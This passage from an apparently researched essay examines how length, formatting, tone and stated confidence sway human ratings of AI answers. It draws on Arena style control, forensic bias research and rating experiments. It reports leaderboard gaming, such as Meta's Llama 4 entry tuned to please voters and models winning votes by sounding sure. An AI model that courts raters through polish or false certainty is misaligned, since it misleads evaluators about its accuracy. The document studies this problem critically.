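$$(\hat\beta,\hat\gamma)=\arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma),\,Y_i\big)$$

The 2024 version has four style features: length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each is the difference between the answers divided by their sum. For length, this is

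$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, the length feature is 20/1020, or about 0.02. If they have 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The same 20-token gap counts 17 times as much between the short answers, where readers are far more likely to notice it. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

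The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. If a model's longer answers tend to do better against the same opponent than its shorter ones, the length coefficient rises.

With all four features included, LMSYS estimated coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure should win about 56% of the time, while an answer one unit higher on lists should win less than 51% of the time.

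Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, and A's answers are one unit longer. Without style control, A's lead in strength is 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, so we would expect A to win 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

### Which models rose and fell

The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed in 2024. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to tell apart.

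| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell furthest, and Claude 3 Opus gained most. (LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B had risen substantially, but its overall rank did not change. It rose from fourth to third on a set of harder prompts.)

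These shifts fit what some users had noticed. LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly when experience suggested otherwise. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, also found Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on LMSYS's site. But agreement with experts' impressions is weak evidence for the method, particularly because those impressions were a reason for developing it.

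Later models wrote more warmly, so Arena extended its adjustment beyond length and formatting to include emojis and sentiment. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the tone of each answer into five levels from very negative to very positive. With the extended adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones by 54% to 46%, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". These raw win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because the newer models were more expressive and presumably also better.

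Users of other leaderboards have shown similar preferences. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, runs a leaderboard on which users compare answers during their ordinary conversations. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

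By October 2026, style control had become the default on Arena's text leaderboard, according to *Chatbot Arena* from the tracking site LLM Reference. It is not the default everywhere. In August 2025, Arena returned its search-model leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry formula because style affected those votes differently. Arena also adds terms to the regression for biases unrelated to style. One, added in May 2026, corrects for an advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

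### What the adjustment can get wrong

LMSYS acknowledges that style control is observational. It compares answers that differ in length, and these may differ in other ways too. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The regression doesn't include a measure of correctness, so it may attribute some of the resulting votes to length. Style control would then remove part of the model's real advantage.

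When LMSYS leaves length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists is 0.111, more than three times its value when length is included. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise include some of the effect of good content.

Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though a longer wait doesn't itself make an answer better. It suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Sometimes the wait did reflect more thought, since versions of Claude that reasoned before answering were slower and beat the versions that didn't on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Some of that drop may have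 been undeserved, because the adjustment could also have removed credit for better answers.

Formatting is probably a safer thing to remove. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text when other software called it, and chose not to prompt it for formatting. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, which seems a fair correction for something so easy to change. (With all the controls together, it stayed ninth.)

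Style control can also remove too little, because any feature it doesn't control for still counts toward the model's measured strength. The 2024 version left out tone. Sentiment control measures how cheerful an answer sounds but not how certain, so a model can still gain votes by sounding sure of itself. This gap is serious because raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed the most errors in assertive answers.

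The length coefficient is also an average over very different questions, so, like OpenAI's deduction on HealthBench, it treats useful detail and padding alike.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which would separate the effects of style from those of content. Another way to do this would be to rewrite both answers in the same neutral style before the vote. Neither method would make votes a measure of truth. The adjusted score only estimates which model people would prefer if the answers matched on the listed features, and a short, plain answer can still win votes from people who overlook a false claim in it.

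### Disputes about the leaderboard

Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, alleges that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis. In one of its examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It thinks statistical corrections are futile because the underlying votes are unreliable.

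Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or what it did with ties, so the 52% may not hold for votes in general. If the votes were a random sample, the figure would be damning, because someone who picked winners by tossing a coin would disagree with about half of all decisive votes. Some disagreement is also reasonable, since people can differ over which of two poems is better. The cake pan example shows that a false answer can win, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, since it promotes a rival evaluation in which experts check every citation and run every piece of code.

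It also criticizes Arena for having no quality control. This has been wrong since at least September 2025, when Arena began discarding votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Such a filter should catch people who click at random, but it won't catch sincere voters who believe a false answer.

A different criticism is that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored above its true strength. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

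The site's operators, who had renamed it LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test several versions, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They estimated that lucky scores add about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new votes come in. Eleven points would raise an even chance of winning to just under 52%.

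The two sides also disagree about what companies gain from the data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result isn't firm evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment does suggest that a company can benefit from knowing what Arena's users ask.

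LMArena's estimate of 11 points covers only the gain from luck. A company that tests many versions can also learn what voters like, and it may then win votes through better content or a more appealing manner. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but Llama 4 gives good reason to doubt this. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That entry was the experimental version of Maverick, which fell when Arena controlled for style and sentiment, so its manner had probably won it some of its votes.

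Companies may still test several versions before release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), makes scores from these tests preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. This deals with scores that are high by chance, but companies can still use the tests to find features that voters like and style control doesn't cover.

The operators now concede part of the critics' case about truth. When Arena introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, it said that checking claims by hand is slow, so "factuality may not always be reflected in human preference votes". The new ranking combines votes with a separate measure of whether the claims in a sample of answers are correct. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if it is true according to verifiable information from credible online sources.

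At launch the ranking was optional, so people who looked at the default leaderboard still saw preferences alone. It is also a weighted combination, so a popular model's votes can offset some of its false claims.

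## The view that the procedure is at fault, argued from forensic science

A statistical adjustment can only work on votes that people have already cast. The third view concerns what happens before the vote: what raters see, in what order, and what they have to write down. On this view, polish can mislead raters, but it would mislead almost anyone in the same position, so changing the procedure would help more than hiring more careful people.

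Forensic examiners compare a pattern from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, marks on a bullet or handwriting, with one from a suspect and decide whether the two have the same source. Fingerprint examiners usually take no measurements and follow no fixed rule about how similar two prints must be. A rater who calls an answer correct because it seems plausible enough makes a similar judgment.

### Why forensic scientists stopped blaming individuals

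For much of the twentieth century, forensic examiners offered their experience as proof of their accuracy. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) quotes a forensic witness who claims an error rate of zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". The testimony may well have helped to convict those people, so the convictions don't show that it was accurate. DNA testing later provided an independent check, and showed that hundreds of prisoners had no link to the biological material from the crimes they were in prison for. In 2009, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found significant weaknesses in how forensic scientists validated their methods, trained examiners and reported results.

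Dishonest, negligent or incompetent examiners make some wrong identifications, and a laboratory can retrain or dismiss them. But Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?*, argues that competent examiners who follow accepted methods also make errors, because of how the mind handles information. Dismissing them would achieve little, since their replacements' minds would work the same way.

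The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror has done much of the research behind this argument. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that people can't process everything they see, so they use expectations to decide what to look at and how to interpret it. This is normally useful, but an examiner who expects two prints to match may see a smudge as a matching detail. Dror considers it a fallacy that integrity or experience protects against this bias. Experience can make it worse, because experts have stronger expectations than beginners. Willpower doesn't solve the problem either, and trying hard to suppress a bias can strengthen it.

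Examiners also find the bias hard to notice in themselves. In *Cognitive bias and blindness* (2017), the psychologist Jeff Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. Many acknowledged bias in other examiners but not in themselves, and most believed they were immune to it or could reduce it by willpower. If raters of AI answers are similar, asking them whether polish has influenced them won't reveal much.

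### The mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield

On March 11, 2004, terrorists attacked commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital photograph of it to the FBI. An FBI computer search produced a list of people with similar prints, and on March 19 the FBI identified one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, as the source. On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI's examiners insisted they were "absolutely confident".

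The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI later apologized.

Three experienced FBI examiners and the court's expert had all made the same mistake. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General partly blamed an unusual coincidence. Examiners compare prints by the points where a ridge ends or splits, and ten points in the crime-scene print roughly matched the prints of both Mayfield and Daoud. The search had made such a coincidence more likely, because it looked for the closest prints in an enormous database that didn't include Daoud's.

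The inspectors also found circular reasoning. Before he saw Mayfield's print, the first examiner marked seven points in the crime-scene print for the computer search, four as ridge endings and three as splits. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type of four points and moved a fifth by one ridge, and each change improved the fit with Mayfield's print. For four of these five points, his original reading later turned out to fit Daoud's.

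In this way, his count of matching points grew from 10 to 15. The examiners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and dots, none of which corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. The head of the unit found one pair of dots "very persuasive", although they appeared in only one of two impressions of Mayfield's finger made on the same day.

The examiner told inspectors from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that he routinely ignored his first reading of a print once he started comparing. No FBI rule prohibited this or required him to write down what he had seen beforehand. The inspectors did not excuse the examiners, who they thought could have avoided the mistake by applying existing principles more strictly. But they also recommended several changes to procedure, including that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it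 with a suspect's, so that there would be a record of any later change to their reading.

When the FBI examiners identified Mayfield, they did not know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. They had learned both facts by the time the Spanish police disagreed, and one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. Mayfield's background therefore probably made the FBI slower to correct the error, but the original bias came from his fingerprint, which the examiners had to see to do their job.

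Raters can fall into the same circular reasoning. A rater who reads that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 and then looks it up may take a page that says "built 1887–1889" as confirmation. If the rater had looked up the opening date first, they would have written down 1889.

### Experiments on contextual bias

Contextual bias is a shift in an expert's judgment caused by information that doesn't help to interpret the evidence. Charlton describes two experiments that he and Dror ran with working fingerprint examiners. In the first, five examiners agreed to be tested at an unannounced time within a year. A colleague then showed each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked whether the prints matched. The pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match five years earlier. Despite instructions to ignore the background,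 three examiners now said that the prints did not match, a fourth said that there was too little information to decide, and only one kept the original judgment.

This is a dramatic result from a tiny experiment with an unusually strong hint. There was also no control group, so we can't tell how many of the five would have changed their minds anyway.

In the second experiment, six examiners each received eight pairs of prints that they had judged in past casework, four as matches and four as non-matches. Half the pairs came with no background information, as a control. The other half came with everyday information that contradicted the earlier judgment. A pair that the examiner had called a non-match might come with news that the suspect had confessed, and a pair called a match might come with news that the suspect was in custody at the time of the crime.

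| Earlier judgment | Background information | Judgments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Match | Suggested a non-match (e.g. suspect in custody) | 4 of 12 |
| Non-match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Non-match | Suggested a match (e.g. confession) | 0 of 12 |

The examiners changed 4 of the 24 judgments that came with background information, the 17% that later papers often cite. But they also changed 2 of the 24 that came without any. A difference of two judgments could easily be chance, particularly as one examiner made three of the six changes. The rate without background information is also close to what other research would predict, since examiners in another study who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time.

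All four changes in the biased half were also away from a match. After hearing of a confession, no examiner changed a non-match to a match, the error that could convict an innocent person. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude a suspect than to identify one. This is a problem for the comparison with AI answers, because polish would have to make raters accept answers they would otherwise have rejected.

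Samples that mix several people's DNA require interpretation, despite DNA evidence's reputation for objectivity. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, examined a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in a plea bargain, and prosecutors could use his testimony only if other evidence supported it. The original analysts concluded that one of the men could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without this background, to 17 analysts from another accredited laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

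The disagreement among the 17 analysts is clear evidence that the task is subjective, because they all worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines. The evidence of bias is weaker. Dror and Hampikian compared the 17 with the original analysts in a single case, which they chose themselves, and did not randomly assign who heard about the plea bargain. The original analysts may simply have been more inclined to include people, as one of the 17 was.

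Better support comes from the number of experiments with similar results. In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, reviewed 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven of the studies tested whether information about the suspect or the crime influenced practitioners or trainees, and nine found that it did. All four studies of how examiners use comparison samples also found an influence, as did all four that told examiners about an earlier decision. Two of the 29 studies were too flawed to be useful as evidence. The count also doesn't show how large the effects are, and researchers may have published fewer of the experiments that found no effect.

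Charlton reports a null result from Schiffer and Champod (2007), who asked people to mark the features in crime-scene prints. Neither case information nor the presence of a suspect's print changed how many features people found. A later study by Schiffer found that the two together could influence the final evaluation. So the first reading of a print may be fairly robust, which is a good reason to have examiners record it before they learn anything else.

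Recent experiments with members of the public have had mixed results. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, had 149 people compare a criminal's photograph with three similar faces. The faces had similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84, supposedly from a computer. People rated the top-scoring face most similar (4.21 out of 7, against 3.58 and 3.20), but they were no more likely to pick it as the criminal. That face always came first, so even the difference in ratings may be due to order. Only 14% of participants passed a simple check of whether they remembered the information, so they were not reading closely.

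In a second task, people were more likely to pick a face as the criminal when it came with a supposed history of similar crimes. But the background information as a whole had only a borderline effect on how similar the faces seemed (*p* = 0.058).

The studies together make it likely that irrelevant information sways some examiners, mostly in difficult cases. In the second fingerprint experiment, five of the six judgments that changed were about prints that other experts had classed as difficult. If polish works the same way, it should sway raters most when they find a claim hard to check.

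### Which information is irrelevant

An examiner can't ignore everything except the two patterns, because some background helps to interpret them. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test based on a distinction drawn by the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let *H* be the proposition that two items have the same source, *A* the proposition that they have different sources, and *E* what the examiner observes in the patterns. A piece of contextual information, *CI*, is task-irrelevant if

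$$p(E\mid H)=p(E\mid H,CI)\quad\text{and}\quad p(E\mid A)=p(E\mid A,CI)$$

The information *CI* is irrelevant if learning it doesn't change how likely the observed patterns would be if the items had the same source, or how likely they would be if they didn't. If it changes either likelihood, it is relevant.

Suppose police found a fingerprint on a curved surface. The curve is relevant because it can distort a print, which makes a difference between two prints from the same finger less surprising. A confession is irrelevant because, if the suspect left the print, the two prints should look alike whether or not the suspect has confessed. The confession may be an excellent reason to think the suspect guilty, but it changes only the probability of *H* before anyone looks at the prints.

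The same test works for a rater checking a claim. Let *H* be that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, *A* that it did not, and *E* what the rater finds in reliable sources. Bold type in the answer does not affect what those sources are likely to contain, whether the claim is true or false, so it is task-irrelevant.

This holds even if polished answers are more often true than plain ones. Polish would then give the rater a reason to expect the claim to be true before checking it, just as a confession gives police a reason to expect a match. But it wouldn't help the rater interpret what the sources say.

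Polish can become relevant when the task changes. If the rater is judging honesty, "there is no doubt about this date" is part of the evidence, because it shows how much certainty the model expressed. The number of citations is irrelevant to truth, but the cited pages may be highly relevant if the rater opens them. The test gives no reason to remove style from a preference vote, because raters aren't being asked whether a claim is true.

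### When context makes examiners more accurate

In a review that Thompson quotes, the psychologist Lee Curley and colleagues wrote that judgments based on irrelevant information "may even promote accurate decision-making". For example, if most suspects who confess are guilty, an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing of a confession will be right more often.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that shows how this could happen. In it, 195 people watched short videos of someone walking down a corridor, and then saw a face. Before some of the faces, they read a statement that the face matched the person in the video. When the face did match, people who had read the statement were more accurate and more confident. Being good at recognising faces made no difference to the effect. But anything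 that makes people readier to say "match" will raise their accuracy when "match" is the right answer, so the improvement doesn't mean that they saw the faces better.

Thompson accepts that context can make an examiner right more often, but argues that it can still make the courts less accurate. Forensic scientists call this the criminalist's paradox. Jurors may count a confession twice if they treat a fingerprint match as independent support for it, without knowing that the examiner declared the match partly because of the confession.

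To show how much a lower threshold could matter, Thompson fitted a signal detection model to the results of a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. In the model, each pair of prints has some degree of perceived similarity. For prints from different fingers, similarity follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For prints from the same finger, the mean is 3.52 and the standard deviation 1.54. In the test, examiners declared an identification when similarity was above 2.97, declared an exclusion when it was below 1.21, and called anything in between inconclusive.

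The value of an identification as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often examiners identify prints from the same finger than prints from different fingers. For an identification threshold *t*, this is

$$LR(t)=\frac{P(\text{identification}\mid H)}{P(\text{identification}\mid A)}=\frac{1-\Phi\left(\frac{t-3.52}{1.54}\right)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

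| Threshold | Same finger, identified | Different fingers, identified | Ratio reported by Thompson | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | about 500 | 430 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | about 250 | 232 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | 38.7 | 37 |

(The formula uses the parameters that Thompson published. They give somewhat lower ratios than the ones in the paper, but the decline is much the same.)

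Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.00 increases correct identifications by about a third and false ones about fifteenfold. An examiner might hardly notice the increase in false identifications because they are so rare to begin with. Out of 1,000 pairs, 900 of them same-finger pairs, the examiner would correctly identify about 754 instead of 576, and falsely identify two instead of none. By that count the examiner has improved, but each identification is now less than a tenth as strong as evidence.

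Thompson then put these examiners into a simplified legal system. In this model, an eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court always convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect, and convicts half the time if the eyewitness does but the examiner finds the prints inconclusive. The court convicts 62.4% of the guilty and 1.6% of the innocent when the examiners' thresholds are 3.00 for identification and 1.25 for exclusion. Lowering both thresholds by one raises those rates to 74.4% and 6.3%, which almost quadruples an innocent suspect's risk of conviction.

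Whether that is a bad trade depends on how many suspects are guilty. Thompson scored each correct verdict +1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. The highest thresholds gave the best total when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the lowest did when 90% were, because the court then had many guilty people to convict and few innocent ones to harm.

This is a large concession to the objection. Thompson also allows that examiners might improve the system if they could reliably use a lower threshold for suspects who were more likely to be guilty. But judging the rest of the case is the court's job, and examiners would have to do it from what police and prosecutors tell them, which may be incomplete or slanted. Even if the system improved overall, innocent people who happened to look guilty would be worse off.

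Albright and colleagues write that Thompson's analysis "proves" that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person, but this holds only within the model. Thompson doesn't claim that the model's conviction rates resemble real ones, and acknowledges that little is known about the thresholds examiners use in casework.

The paradox is, if anything, clearer for AI answers. A rater who knows that a model is right 90% of the time could accept every answer without reading it and be right 90% of the time. But the ratings would be useless to the developer, who collected them to find out which answers were wrong and whether the next version was better.

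Polish can also make ratings weaker evidence of truth in a less extreme way. In the earlier example of 100 answers, raters at first accepted 90% of the true answers and 50% of the false ones, so a mark of "correct" had a likelihood ratio of 1.8. When polish lowered only their threshold for accepting an answer, they accepted 99% and 80%, and the ratio fell to about 1.2. A developer who scores models separately for style and truth may also count polish twice, if polish has raised the truth ratings.

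### Polish as a bias within the evidence

Dror lists eight sources of bias, of which three come from the case, four from the person handling it, and one from human nature. The table gives an example of each from legal or forensic work, with a possible counterpart in rating AI answers. The counterparts are analogies, and most are untested.

| Source | Legal or forensic example | Possible counterpart for raters |
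|---|---|---|
| Data | A horrific crime arouses anger or sympathy | The answer's own polish |
| Reference materials | A suspect's print guides the reading of a crime-scene print | The answer guides the reading of a source |
| Contextual information | The examiner hears of a criminal record | The rater knows which company made the model |
| Base rate | Most similar deaths in the past were homicides | The rater has rarely found an error |
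| Organizational factors | One side in a trial hired the expert | The rater's employer hopes its model will win |
| Training and education | Police learn to presume that suspects are guilty | Rating guidelines praise thorough answers |
| Personal factors | The detective was once a victim of the same crime | The answer agrees with the rater's politics |
| Human nature | Everyone relies on expectations | The same |

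Polish belongs in Dror's category of data because it is part of what the rater has to examine. This stretches the category a little, because Dror's examples of biasing data work through emotions such as sympathy and disgust, whereas polish would work mainly by making the answer seem competent.

Its place in the table matters because most of the information in the forensic experiments was separate from the evidence. A confession is in a police file, and a fingerprint examiner can compare two prints without opening it. Laboratories can therefore withhold such information from the examiner, for example by having a case manager pass on only what the task requires, or delay it through sequential unmasking, which reveals information in a fixed order. An AI company can hide a model's name from raters just as easily, but it can't hide an answer's wording because raters have to read the answer.

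Handwriting analysis has the same difficulty. An examiner deciding who wrote a ransom note needs to see the shapes of the letters, and can't do that without reading the threat. A laboratory could cut the note into single letters, but this would destroy the spacing and the joins between letters, which are also evidence. Similarly, a company could split an answer into single claims or rewrite it in plain language. Either change might remove a qualification that made a claim true, or the confident phrase that made the answer dishonest.

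Polish is also harder to avoid than most forensic context. Dror cites a finding that fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history in over 40% of cases, but in many cases they don't. Every answer has some style, so there is no neutral version to use as a standard. A very plain answer could bias raters against it.

Raters have one advantage over fingerprint examiners, who can't look up whose finger left a print and have only the two patterns to compare. Before reading the answer, someone rating a factual claim can often find the truth in a source that the model didn't write. The rater then needs to read the answer only to see what it claims, so polish has much less chance to influence the rating.

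The forensic research therefore partly supports the third view. It gives good reason to think that competent, honest people can be biased without noticing, and that the order in which they see things matters. But an examiner who learns of a confession has new information about the case, whereas polish adds no facts, so the size of the bias in forensic work is no guide to the size of polish's effect. Only experiments that vary the style of AI answers can measure how much polish sways the people who rate them.

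## How far length, stated confidence and citations move judgements of correctness

Raters mistake polish for accuracy only if style changes how likely they think an answer is to be true. Researchers can test this by showing different people the same answer in different styles and asking each how likely it is to be correct.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how length and stated confidence affect judgements of correctness among 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and each model wrote explanations of its answers. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

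### Two gaps between people and models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Users normally see neither number, so they have to guess the model's confidence from its prose.

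The calibration gap is how much worse people's confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. To measure it, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here *B*ₘ is one group of answers, *N* is the total number of answers, and conf and acc are the group's average confidence and accuracy. If someone is 90% confident in each answer in a group and 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 0.30.

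The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC measures sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, without requiring a yes/no verdict.

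The first experiment, with 122 of the participants, used the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only a little better than chance at judging whether answers were correct. The prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, so right and wrong answers both came with a defence.

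The calibration errors arose partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, in which participants gave wrong answers nearly as much credit as right ones.

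### Length

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 other people explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Each question appeared with all three lengths, but different people saw each version.

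People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25. This means that the data are 25 times as likely if length matters as if it doesn't. They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, with a Bayes factor above 100. (A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is.)

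Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference. In signal detection terms, length seems to have lowered people's threshold for believing an answer while leaving their sensitivity about the same, which is the kind of change that inflates a model's score most.

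Longer explanations also make more claims, so length wasn't only a matter of polish here. But people became more confident without getting better at spotting wrong answers, which suggests that the extra claims weren't useful evidence.

Longer answers don't always mislead people more. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether GPT-5 had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. Seven of its answers contained planted errors. The researchers divided the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of how often people accepted each kind of answer, and the implied sensitivity (*d′*).

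| Length | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.3 |

People judged the medium-length answers most accurately but accepted them less often than the others. The average of their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was about 63% for medium-length answers and 74% for the others.

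This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Each question came with an answer of only one length, so the errors in the medium group may simply have been easier to spot. The 95% confidence intervals for catching an error also overlap, running from 13% to 42% for short answers and from 36% to 71% for medium ones. The statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others, but with an average of just over two wrong answers per length, it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions.

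The errors were also unusual because Friedman and colleagues changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could notice the mismatch. One participant described "a switch at the end". Readers have no such clue when a consistent paragraph contains a false date, and a longer explanation might make that error more convincing.

The two studies are compatible. Steyvers and colleagues have good evidence that adding or lengthening an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgment. Friedman and colleagues give a reason to doubt that confidence keeps rising steadily with every extra sentence, but they can't say where the rise stops.

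### Stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded, using phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose at each step. The Bayes factors were above 100 for all three models, which is stronger evidence than they found for a difference between long and short explanations.

The bare statements differ only in how sure the model sounds, so they come close to a pure test of tone. But the statistical tests covered all three lengths together, and the longer explanations also differed in content, because the model had to give reasons for doubt to sound unsure. In one example, its short explanation for answer A ended by saying that the correct answer was D, which gave participants who read it a good reason to lower their estimate.

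A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the model rewrite its ordinary explanation to sound more or less sure, which left most of the reasoning the same. The results were similar. This supports the earlier finding by Hosking and colleagues that crowdworkers missed the most errors in assertive answers.

Relying on stated confidence can be reasonable. If a model says "I am not sure" mostly when it is likely to be wrong, people should trust those answers less. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence of 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" to confidence above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" to anything higher. They kept only the ratings for which the participant had happened to see the matching wording.

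Among these ratings, people's AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary explanations. Their calibration error also fell for all three models. The change in wording helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones because it gave them information they didn't otherwise have.

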